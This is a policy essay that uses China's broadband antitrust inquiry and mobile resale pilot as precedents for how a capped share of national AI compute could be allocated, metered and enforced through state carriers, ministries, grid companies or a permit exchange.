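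This is the same kind of margin squeeze that a carrier could apply to an AI developer. Hou, in *Some aspects of price squeeze within the European Union*, treats the supplier's intention to drive its competitors out as part of the definition. One way to test for a squeeze is to ask whether the carrier's own retail business could survive if it had to buy capacity at the rivals' price:

retail price − wholesale price ≥ retail costs

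If the carrier's retail costs are also 35 yuan, it fails the test, because 100 − 75 leaves only 25 yuan to cover them. The carrier may still make a good profit, since carrying the traffic might cost it only 20 yuan.

Even if the carrier charged website companies the same 75 yuan, the provider would still lose 10 yuan per household.

### MIIT's part in the price

MIIT regulated what networks paid each other for traffic and set a maximum access fee, so the carriers weren't entirely free to set their own fees. China Telecom could therefore argue that its prices were legal because they were below that maximum.

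European courts had already rejected a similar defence. In 2003, the European Commission found that Deutsche Telekom had squeezed its competitors' margins, and a court upheld the decision in 2008 even though the company had complied with telecom regulation. The German state was a large shareholder in Deutsche Telekom but didn't control the Commission, whereas China's investigators, telecom regulator and carriers all answered to the same central government.

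The defence is stronger under Meng's reading of Chinese law. She argues that a state firm can't be liable for a price the government sets exactly, and that anyone who objects has to get the pricing rule changed. If the government sets only a maximum, the firm still has some choice. The defence therefore depended on how much freedom MIIT's rules had left the carriers.

Changing those rules could sharply reduce charges. Marbridge Daily's *MII Lowers Inter-network Settlement Fees by 60%* (2008) reported that in January 2008 MIIT's predecessor issued a new formula for settling traffic charges at internet exchange points, which cut them by 60% from the version issued three months earlier. China Unicom was one of the main beneficiaries. It had no backbone of its own at the time and had complained that unfair charges forced thousands of its internet cafés to close.

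Later that year, the government reorganised the industry and encouraged China Unicom to merge with China Netcom, the dominant network company in the north. By 2011, China Unicom was itself accused of overcharging smaller networks. It had been state-owned throughout, so its changed market position seems to explain its behaviour better than its ownership does.

By 2011, some in the industry thought that the ceiling, last cut in 2008, was far too high and that the ministry would have to revise it again. A price ceiling needs regular updates when costs are falling quickly, and this would also apply to a ceiling on AI lease prices.

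### The carriers' promises and what came of them

Under the Anti-Monopoly Law, the NDRC could fine each company between 1% and 10% of its revenue for the previous year. Li put China Telecom's 2010 revenue from internet access at 50 billion yuan and China Unicom's at close to 30 billion. On that basis, the two fines could have totalled between 0.8 billion and 8 billion yuan.

The law also lets a company ask for the investigation to be suspended if it promises to fix the problem. Both carriers did so on 2 December 2011, less than a month after Li's television interview, in statements that Connectivity Business called very similar. The lawyers Ning, Sun and colleagues write that both companies promised to improve connections with other networks and the way they priced leased lines. They say China Telecom also promised to charge China Tietong, a smaller network, less for direct connection and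 to cut the public's unit price for internet access by about 35% within five years. China Unicom agreed to lower charges but gave no amount or date, according to China Daily's *China's telecom giants fail to soothe consumers* (2011).

The promises to competitors were much less precise than the one to the public. In its annual report for 2011, China Telecom said it would "further standardize" its leased-line tariffs, which were under investigation. China Tietong, the only competitor it offered a lower price, belonged to China Mobile's state-owned group.

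Cutting retail prices can make a squeeze worse. In the earlier example, a 35% cut would reduce the household's bill to 65 yuan. A provider that still paid 75 yuan for capacity would lose 45 yuan per household instead of 10, and would need capacity at 30 yuan to break even. The public would benefit from lower prices in the short run, but the carriers' competitors could disappear faster.

Ning, Wu and Sun write in *Latest Development re NDRC's Antitrust Investigation against China Telecom* that by mid-December, the NDRC had reportedly told China Telecom its plan was "too vague and too difficult to monitor". The NDRC asked for amounts and deadlines and wanted the details published. In March 2012, according to Ning, Wu and Sun, an NDRC official said the carriers had completed a 100G expansion of bandwidth and promised further price cuts.

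About three years after the inquiry became public, the NDRC was still assessing whether the carriers had kept their promises. It said that broadband prices had fallen by 40% since 2011 and that the carriers had gradually opened their backbones. No fine or formal end to the case is publicly known.

That fall in prices is weak evidence that the inquiry worked, because technology was making bandwidth cheaper anyway and the figure doesn't show what rival providers paid. Before the carriers made their promises, Li had estimated that effective competition could lower access prices by 27% to 38% in five years, according to The New Economy's *Chinese broadband monopolised*. China Telecom's promise of 35% fell within that range, so the company may have offered roughly what the regulator wanted. The investigation probably sped up the new connections, which the carriers began adding within months.

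In 2020, MIIT dealt with another part of the problem by ending the one-way fees that China Mobile had been paying China Telecom and China Unicom to exchange internet traffic. China Mobile was also a very large state carrier, and a small private provider had much less influence over the rules on such fees.

### What common ownership did to enforcement

The NDRC could embarrass the carriers and get concessions from them. A general account of Chinese antitrust enforcement on Oxford University Press's blog describes how the commission used state media to shame companies into lowering prices, sometimes causing losses in market value far greater than any fine. Li's television interview fits that pattern. The commission had also increased its price-monopoly staff from 26 to 46 officials that year, still a small team to supervise pricing across the whole economy.

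A fine on China Telecom would have been an awkward punishment, because the state would have paid much of it to itself. The company's state-owned parent held 70.89% of its shares in April 2012, so the state would have borne about 3.5 billion yuan of the maximum 5 billion yuan fine, and outside shareholders the other 1.5 billion. The fine could still have hurt the managers' careers, but the government could do that without an antitrust case.

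Meng saw the inquiry as a strong signal that the law applied equally to state firms. She also predicted that suspending investigations in return for promises might become a typical way to close cases against them. That prediction has held up better in the carriers' case, although not even a formal suspension is publicly known.

In June 2025, the market regulator in Zhejiang province fined local subsidiaries of all three carriers for fixing prices in the city of Zhuji, according to MLex's *China's Big Three telecom subsidiaries fined for price-fixing in Zhejiang* (2025). The investigation covered only that city and took more than four years. Light Reading's *China reins in big tech as Telecom Law makes a comeback*, published before the fines, goes too far in claiming that no major state-owned company had ever faced an antitrust case.

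Such delays would seriously harm an AI developer, because a company that couldn't get a training cluster might fall behind within months, and a finding in its favour four years later would be little help.

### The mobile resale pilot

In the 2013 resale pilot, by contrast, MIIT set rules for the carriers before trade began. A reseller, often called a virtual operator, has no radio network. It buys calls, messages and data from a carrier and handles its own brand, prices and customer service.

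MIIT published the rules on 17 May 2013, after four months of public consultation. Hui, Zhou and colleagues (2013), in *Pilot Program for Mobile Communications Resale Business*, summarise what each carrier had to do:

- sign up at least two resellers, without exclusive contracts
- give them service at least as good as its own
- charge them less than its lowest public retail price for the same type of service

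Resellers had to be mainly privately owned. MIIT's predecessor had removed resale from the list of permitted telecom businesses in 2003, so private firms had had no legal way to enter the market for ten years.

To enter the market, a reseller also needed a contract with a carrier. The carriers had to choose at least two partners, but no applicant had a right to be chosen. If a reseller and a carrier later had a dispute, the telecom authorities or their affiliated agencies would settle it.

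### Why the wholesale price rule left so little margin

The price rule required wholesale prices to be lower than retail prices, but it did not require them to be low enough for resellers to cover their costs, so carriers could still squeeze them. An early draft, quoted by China Daily (2013), contained the rule in almost the same words, and an official said such terms were meant to create fair competition.

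If a carrier's lowest retail price for data is 10 yuan per gigabyte, it can charge a reseller 9.9 yuan and still comply. A reseller that spends another 2 yuan per gigabyte on billing, marketing and customer service has to charge 11.9 yuan to break even, but its customers can buy the same data from the carrier for 10 yuan.

A rule that protected the reseller's margin would require a minimum discount from the carrier's retail price. If that price was 10 yuan and the reseller's retail costs were 2 yuan, the wholesale price could be at most 8 yuan, a 20% discount. If the carrier then halved its retail price to 5 yuan, the minimum discount would have to rise to 40%, because 20% would leave the reseller only 1 yuan to cover the same 2 yuan of costs.

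Data packages make wholesale and retail prices harder to compare. If the carrier also sells 20 gigabytes for 100 yuan, each gigabyte costs 5 yuan. Unless the package counts as the "same type" of service as data bought one gigabyte at a time, the carrier can keep its wholesale price at 9.9 yuan while most of its own customers pay about half as much. But many people don't use their whole allowance. A customer who uses only 12 of the 20 gigabytes pays about 8.3 yuan for each gigabyte used, so the carrier could reasonably argue that 5 yuan is too low a benchmark.

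Resellers complained that wholesale prices were higher than retail prices, a problem the Chinese industry called 批零倒挂. Carriers kept launching cheaper packages, and wholesale rates were slow to follow. MIIT pressed the carriers to adjust the rates, so the written formula evidently wasn't enough on its own. China Unicom was more willing to work with resellers than China Mobile, perhaps because it had fewer customers of its own to lose.

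Even so, more than 40 resellers had obtained licences under the pilot by September 2015, according to TMTPost. That month, officials summoned seven of them over spam from numbers beginning with 170, a prefix used by resellers. In 2016, MIIT ordered resellers to recheck the identity of every customer on their 170 and 171 numbers by the end of the year and cut off those who didn't register properly. The carriers had to finish registering their own customers too. If private firms resold compute under a cap, the government would probably expect similar checks on users.

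MIIT planned to end the pilot at the end of 2015, but resellers didn't get full licences until 2018. Alibaba and Xiaomi were among the first 15 recipients that July. Full licences removed the risk that the business would end with the pilot, but resellers still had to buy from the carriers. The resellers remain in business, partly by serving connected devices and other niches, but none has become a serious rival to the three carriers.

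### Where the comparison with AI compute fails

The resale formula would be difficult to apply to compute. Carriers publish retail prices for phone service, but China Mobile has no public price for the training time it uses for its own Jiutian models. A regulator could instead use the prices other customers pay for leases, but the chips, cluster size and contract length would have to be similar. For token sales, the regulator could at least test whether a developer paying the carrier's lease price could match the carrier's token price.

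Developers also have many more suppliers than internet providers had in 2011. The carriers hold at most about 13% of China's AI compute, and private clouds compete with them. In the European cases that Hou reviews, the companies found to have squeezed competitors were all dominant suppliers. A French company's complaint failed partly because it could buy the metal it needed elsewhere. An AI developer's complaint against China Mobile today would have the same weakness, since the developer could lease machines from Alibaba Cloud or DataCanvas.

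An AI developer with enough money can also buy its own chips, but an internet provider couldn't realistically build a second national backbone, and a mobile reseller couldn't build a network without radio frequencies from the state.

Network links are the closest match to 2011, because a private data centre may still need a carrier's lines to reach its customers. Even there, Fang Lei described a steep fall in the price of the Jinan–Beijing line, which doesn't look like a squeeze.

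A compute cap that fixed the number of AI chips would create a problem that neither episode had, because every cluster leased to one developer would be unavailable to the others. In 2011, the carriers could answer complaints by adding bandwidth, and a provider could get more capacity without anyone else getting less.

A price rule would then not be enough, because a carrier with too few cards for everyone could charge every developer the same fair price and still sell none to MiniMax. The resale rules, as Hui and colleagues summarise them, covered price, quality and the number of partners, but set no minimum amount that a carrier had to sell. Similar rules for capped compute would need a minimum, and someone other than the carrier would have to set it for each developer.

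## Three ways a capped share could pass through the carriers

If a ministry set a minimum for each developer, someone would still have to supply the machines, count their use and stop anyone who went over. The carriers could do a little of this work or nearly all of it. The three designs below are illustrations, not forecasts, and no known Chinese document proposes any of them:

- *Own pool*: the carriers divide only the machines they control, and private firms keep their own chips.
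- *Ministry shares*: ministries fix each firm's share, and the carriers host machines, meter use and cut off anyone who exceeds the limit.
- *Single channel*: every developer has to get large-scale compute through a carrier.

### One request for 10 EFLOPS

Suppose a private laboratory wants 10 EFLOPS for 90 days to train a model. That is the rated speed of about 10,100 H100s. If the chips run at 40% of that speed, the job performs:

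10^19 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

The job uses about 21.8 million card-hours, which would cost 280 million yuan at the 2025 price of 12.8 yuan per card-hour. Only a fairly loose cap would allow it. The job is 31 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, though *A Narrow Path* would permit it under licence.

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of computing capacity in mid-2026, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026). The job needs about 0.5% of that, or 9% of China Mobile's reported capacity. If a tenth of China Mobile's fleet were free, the job would use nearly all of the free machines. That tenth is a rough upper bound based on the company's utilisation claim, and the free machines may be scattered across many sites, whereas the laboratory needs them in one place.

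| | Own pool | Ministry shares | Single channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Each carrier, for its own machines | NDRC and MIIT | Carriers, under general rules from the ministries |
| Who executes | The same carrier | Carriers, as hosts and meters | Carriers |
| Price rule | Market-set | Market-set for machines, fixed fee for metering | Government-guided |
| Order of priority | Whatever the carrier's contracts say | A ministry's list | Classes of user set by a ministry |
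| Route of appeal | Courts, perhaps a complaint to MIIT | Review by the ministry, then a court or the State Council | A new body with short deadlines |
| New legal power | Limits on all chip owners, nothing extra for carriers | Power to set shares, and to meter and cut off users | A ban on getting large-scale compute elsewhere |

### The carriers divide only their own machines

Under the own-pool design, the state would limit how much compute each owner may hold, perhaps starting from what the owner has now. Each owner would choose its own customers. The laboratory would negotiate with China Mobile much as it would today, except that China Mobile couldn't buy more chips to meet demand.

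The obvious danger is that a carrier favors its own AI teams. If the team behind China Mobile's Jiutian models took half of the 11.3 EFLOPS that might be free, the laboratory could get at most about 5.6 EFLOPS, and its 90-day job would take 160 days.

The Telecommunications Regulations bar an operator from refusing, delaying or suspending service to a user without good reason. A user dissatisfied with the operator's response can complain to the regulator, which must reply within 30 days. But it isn't settled whether leasing a training cluster counts as a telecom service, and a full cluster is a good reason to refuse. The normal maximum fine is only 100,000 yuan, less than 0.04% of the value of this lease, although the regulator can suspend the business in serious cases.

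The laboratory is better protected by its ability to go elsewhere. Other owners hold nearly nine-tenths of the country's AI compute, so Alibaba Cloud or DataCanvas might take the job. For the same reason, the carriers would have little part in enforcing the cap under the own-pool design, and someone else would have to check that Tencent stayed within its limit. Basing limits on existing fleets would also reward firms that bought chips early and leave a new start-up with no share of its own.

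### Ministries set the shares and the carriers meter them

China already has a system of this kind for electricity. The NDRC's *电力负荷管理办法（2023 年版）* (2023) makes the commission responsible for managing electricity demand nationally, while local authorities organise the work. Grid companies install the control devices, keep them running and carry out the measures, which range from voluntary, paid cuts in demand to rationing.

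Local plans add an order of priority. *深圳市 2024 年电力负荷管理实施方案*, Shenzhen's plan for 2024, calls for a list of users whose combined demand equals 30% of the city's historical peak. The city can cut their supply in six steps of 5%, depending on the size of the shortage. The plan protects households, farming and important public services. Applied to national compute, one 5% step would be about 109 EFLOPS, or almost eleven jobs like the laboratory's.

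Shanghai's winter electricity plan, *2024 年上海市迎峰度冬有序用电方案*, lists important users, businesses that serve daily needs, strategic emerging industries and certain innovative small firms among those to protect first. An AI developer might well qualify under a similar list for compute, and its priority would then depend on how officials classified it.

The grid companies help shape these plans as well as carry them out. In Shanghai, the local grid company submitted a proposal before the city's economic commission issued the plan. In Shenzhen, the planning commission and the local power supplier wrote the plan together. If ministries set compute shares in the same way, China Mobile could influence a rival's share without formal power to set it.

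Electricity rationing deals with temporary shortages, whereas a compute cap might last for years. Chinese telecom law's rules on radio frequencies and telephone numbers are a closer precedent because they deal with permanent scarcity. The state plans and allocates these resources, and MIIT can assign them directly or auction them. Recipients must pay for them, start using them by a deadline and reach a minimum scale of use. A firm that transfers or leases them without permission can have its illegal gains confiscated and be fined three to five times that amount.

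Under these rules, the carriers are applicants and the ministry decides. The same approach would work fairly well for compute. MIIT could give the laboratory 10 EFLOPS for 90 days, take the share back if training didn't start on time, and forbid subletting. The regulations don't list compute as a scarce resource, so the State Council would probably have to amend them or issue new ones.

The carriers would then play roughly the role that Heim and colleagues propose for compute providers. They would need legal backing to cut customers off, since the telecom rules forbid operators from interrupting some kinds of network access without approval. Verification could also raise privacy problems, because the rules let only police, state security and prosecutors inspect the content of communications. It is unclear how far that protection would extend to a customer's training data on leased machines.

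False reporting would be a serious problem if shares were totals of operations. Suppose the laboratory's chips ran at 40% of their rated speed but the laboratory reported 30%. The record would show 2.3×10^25 operations instead of 3.1×10^25. The missing 7.8×10^24 operations would be more than twice the estimated training compute of DeepSeek's V3. A carrier could also overstate a competitor's use so that the competitor reached its limit early.

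A share of machine time would be harder to falsify. The carrier would count how many chips of each type the laboratory had and for how long, without needing to measure how heavily they were used. Inefficient developers would get less training from the same share, but they would have a reason to improve their software. Sending the same records to the customer and the ministry every day would help catch a carrier that overcounted.

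Privately owned chips are a bigger problem. A grid company can measure and cut a factory's electricity because the power arrives on its wires. A carrier's fibre brings data to Tencent's computing centre, but the traffic doesn't show how much computation the chips are doing. The ministry would have to put meters inside the centre or make Tencent move its chips to a carrier's building. Tencent would have good reason to object to China Mobile reading those meters, because both companies sell cloud services.

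### Every developer goes through a carrier

The single-channel design would remove that gap by banning large private clusters from operating outside the carriers' control. In mid-2026, about 1,900 EFLOPS of China's AI compute lay outside the carriers' combined count, nearly seven times the amount included in it. Not all of that compute is in large clusters, but the carriers would still have to take over or manage far more than they do now.

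The telecom rules contain one possible legal route. They divide services into "basic" ones, such as running public networks, and "value-added" ones built on those networks. A company needs at least 51% state ownership to offer basic services. MIIT can make partial adjustments to the list of services, so it could try to classify large-scale compute leasing as basic, which would bar most private clouds from selling it. Critics could fairly argue that a change this big goes beyond a partial adjustment. Even if the reclassification held up, Alibaba could keep training models on its own chips, because it wouldn't be selling a telecom service.

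Closing that route would require a new law forcing private owners to give up control of their large clusters. MIIT's emergency powers wouldn't be enough, because they only let it commandeer telecom facilities, with the State Council's approval, to keep important communications running after an event such as a major natural disaster.

If the laboratory already owned 10,000 suitable chips, it might have to hand them to China Telecom and lease them back. At 12.8 yuan per card-hour, leasing them for 90 days would cost about 280 million yuan, minus any compensation the laboratory received. A laboratory without chips could apply only to the three state carriers.

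A useful appeal body for compute would need to rule within days or be able to reserve the machines while it considered the case. The nearest existing procedure is for disputes over connecting two telecom networks. The regulator first mediates for up to 45 days. If that fails, it invites outside experts to propose a solution and then imposes a decision. Half of the laboratory's 90 days could pass before the experts met.

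This design would also push developers to rent compute abroad, as MiniMax already does in Singapore. International communications must pass through MIIT-approved gateways, so the carriers could see some of the traffic. But the traffic wouldn't show them how many chips were running abroad, and a developer could carry its training data out on disks.

Foreign governments could help. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the reporting of large data centres and large foreign cloud computing jobs among the duties a state could impose. If Singapore required such reports and shared them, Beijing could count the laboratory's job against its Chinese share. Without that cooperation, the carriers would control the domestic supply while the largest developers did more of their training overseas.

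### Who else could administer the shares

Beijing could still choose another administrator. According to China Securities Journal, the State Council called on 20 July 2026 for more attention to management mechanisms for the six infrastructure networks but did not say who should manage compute.

**Ministries and their institutes.** A ministry already has the public authority that a carrier lacks, and doesn't compete with AI developers. CAICT, MIIT's research institute, has worked on compute identifiers and metering. The National Data Administration has the test platform for monitoring. By late August, the platform covered 1.45 million PFLOPS and had more than 20 scheduling operators, according to Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). That capacity is about two-thirds of MIIT's national total for the end of June. Neither body is known to be able to stop a job on someone else's machines,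 so both would need hosts to carry out their decisions.

They would also have to agree on what to count. The two official totals for mid-2026 differ by 215 EFLOPS, enough to run 21 jobs like the laboratory's at once.

**Grid companies.** A power company can cut off a private data centre without entering it. The laboratory's cluster would draw roughly 12.6 MW before cooling, which would be hard to hide from its electricity supplier, but the meter reading wouldn't show who the computing was for. China Southern Power Grid and China Telecom are already combining their data in the industry node they are building with a clean-power company to move work towards green power. Lin (2026), in *国家队组团推动“算力跟着绿电走”*, reports that the node will schedule jobs using both electricity signals and the state of the machines, and that the partners aim to finish it by June 2027. The combined data could also help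 inspectors notice a cluster that had reported less computing than its electricity use suggested.

**A new state company.** SASAC said in January 2026 that it would continue to form new central state firms, particularly for strategic security, public services and similar purposes. *国资委:扎实做好新央企组建和战略性重组* (Jiang, 2026) gives China Yajiang Group and China Changan Automobile Group as examples from 2025. A new company could take over the carriers' AI clusters and lease them out without developing any models itself. That would deal with self-preference better than rules inside China Mobile could. But if the three carriers owned the company together, as they did when they set up China Tower in 2014 to run their shared mobile masts, it would still have to consider their interests. Setting up a company might also take longer than a new cap would allow.

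**A neutral exchange.** Developers could instead buy and sell permits to compute. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes Plan A, a scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap their production of compute and robots. The state auctions freely tradable permits and pays the revenue to the public as a dividend. According to the paper, this should be harder to evade than a tax on existing machines, because a firm has to buy the permit before it builds.

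The industry in Plan A is far larger than today's. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, quotes a 2032 American limit equal to 5 billion H100s, more than 2,000 times China's capacity in mid-2026. The commentary predicts that this part of the deal will be the hardest to negotiate.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable allowances within an AI industry and proves, in a mathematical model, that rational companies would use fewer operations with the system than without it. Some could be better off. The proof assumes that the allowances are enforced, so it is of limited help in choosing an administrator. It does suggest that firms would use less computing if they could profit from what they saved.

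An exchange would let the laboratory obtain permission to use compute separately from the machines themselves. The laboratory could buy a permit for 10 EFLOPS for 90 days from a firm that had finished training, then take it to any supplier. China Mobile could still refuse to lease machines to the laboratory, but couldn't stop it from using the permit at Alibaba Cloud. A rich competitor could outbid the laboratory, or hoard permits to keep it from training, so the exchange would need to limit how many each firm could hold.

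China's electricity market offers a model for supervising such an exchange. *电力市场监管办法*, the rules for that market, put the National Energy Administration in charge of supervising traders, trading centres, dispatchers and grid companies. Its oversight includes market entry, settlement and information disclosure. The dispatchers are not fully independent, because they belong to the grid companies. A compute exchange run by China Mobile's scheduling office would have the same flaw and a further one, because China Mobile would also be bidding on the exchange.

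*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sets out a useful test for all these bodies, drawn from the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities share limited resources such as fisheries and irrigation water. In the arrangements that lasted, users generally had a say in the rules, monitors answered to the users, penalties rose with the seriousness of the offence, and disputes got a quick and cheap hearing.

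A carrier would be a poor monitor because it would be watching its own competitors. A ministry would have less of a conflict of interest but wouldn't answer to developers either. An exchange with developers on its board might monitor best, although the biggest firms could dominate it. Ostrom's communities governed themselves, so her findings are only a loose guide to a limit that Beijing had accepted in a treaty and imposed from above.

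### Which utility rules carry over

Officials and companies in China often compare compute to water or electricity. *国内外算力网与电力网、通信网建设及运营模式比较研究* (Jing, Zhang and Li, 2026) tests the comparison by examining how computing, power and telecom networks handle investment, scheduling, prices and universal service. It concludes that computing networks can't simply copy the other two, because compute can be stored, jobs can move to another place or time, and technical standards haven't settled.

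Their point about storage needs qualifying. Idle chip time can't be recovered, but a developer can store work by delaying a job or keeping a finished model. If a cap limited total operations, the developer could also save an unused permit for later. Because jobs can be delayed, computing is easier to ration than electricity. A hospital can't go a week without lights, but a laboratory could save its progress, stop for a week and resume.

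*Universal service* is the duty to provide a basic service to everyone, even where it loses money. MIIT can assign this duty to particular telecom operators or invite bids for it, and the rules provide for compensating their costs. Universal service would work for a small guaranteed amount of compute, but not for training large models. Giving 10,000 small firms the equivalent of one H100 each would take about as much capacity as the laboratory's single job, so under a cap officials would have to choose between the two.

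*Equal treatment* carries over to compute better. A dominant telecom operator must let other networks connect to its own, under published procedures that MIIT has approved. It must also give them service at least as good as it gives its own subsidiaries. Applied to compute, this second duty would forbid China Mobile from keeping its fastest clusters for Jiutian and offering the laboratory slower ones. The duty to connect everyone would be much harder to apply to a capped fleet.

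*Common measurement* is still missing. Unlike a kilowatt-hour, which is the same whichever power station it comes from, an hour on one AI chip can be worth several on another. Jing and colleagues recommend a unified measure. According to Zhu and Li, the new electricity-industry node plans to use tokens, which are a weak measure of computation.

DataCanvas has a more suitable unit, modelled on the kilowatt-hour. One unit is 312 trillion operations per second for one hour, and China Securities Journal gives the price as 18 yuan. If the company counts only operations that the chips actually perform, the laboratory's job would take about 27.7 million units and cost 500 million yuan, compared with 280 million for leasing whole H100s at the 2025 price. The lease becomes cheaper once a chip runs at more than about 22% of its rated speed. The unit therefore suits occasional users better than a large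 laboratory. DataCanvas's Fang Lei says such users rarely use their chips more than 20% of the time. A regulator could still count shares in these units without adopting the price, if every supplier measured them the same way.

*Regulated tariffs* are less common in electricity and telecoms than the comparison suggests. China traded 61.4% of its electricity on the market in 2023, more than 90% of it under medium- and long-term contracts, according to *电力统一大市场建设取得新成效*. Carriers likewise set their own retail prices, while the state sets the rules for what they pay to connect to each other's networks. In both industries, the state mainly controls prices for the network that competitors have to share.

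With ministry shares, that approach would mean regulating the fees for metering, hosting and network links while leaving lease prices to the market. Everyone would have to share the carriers' machines under a single channel, so the state would have to control the lease price as well.
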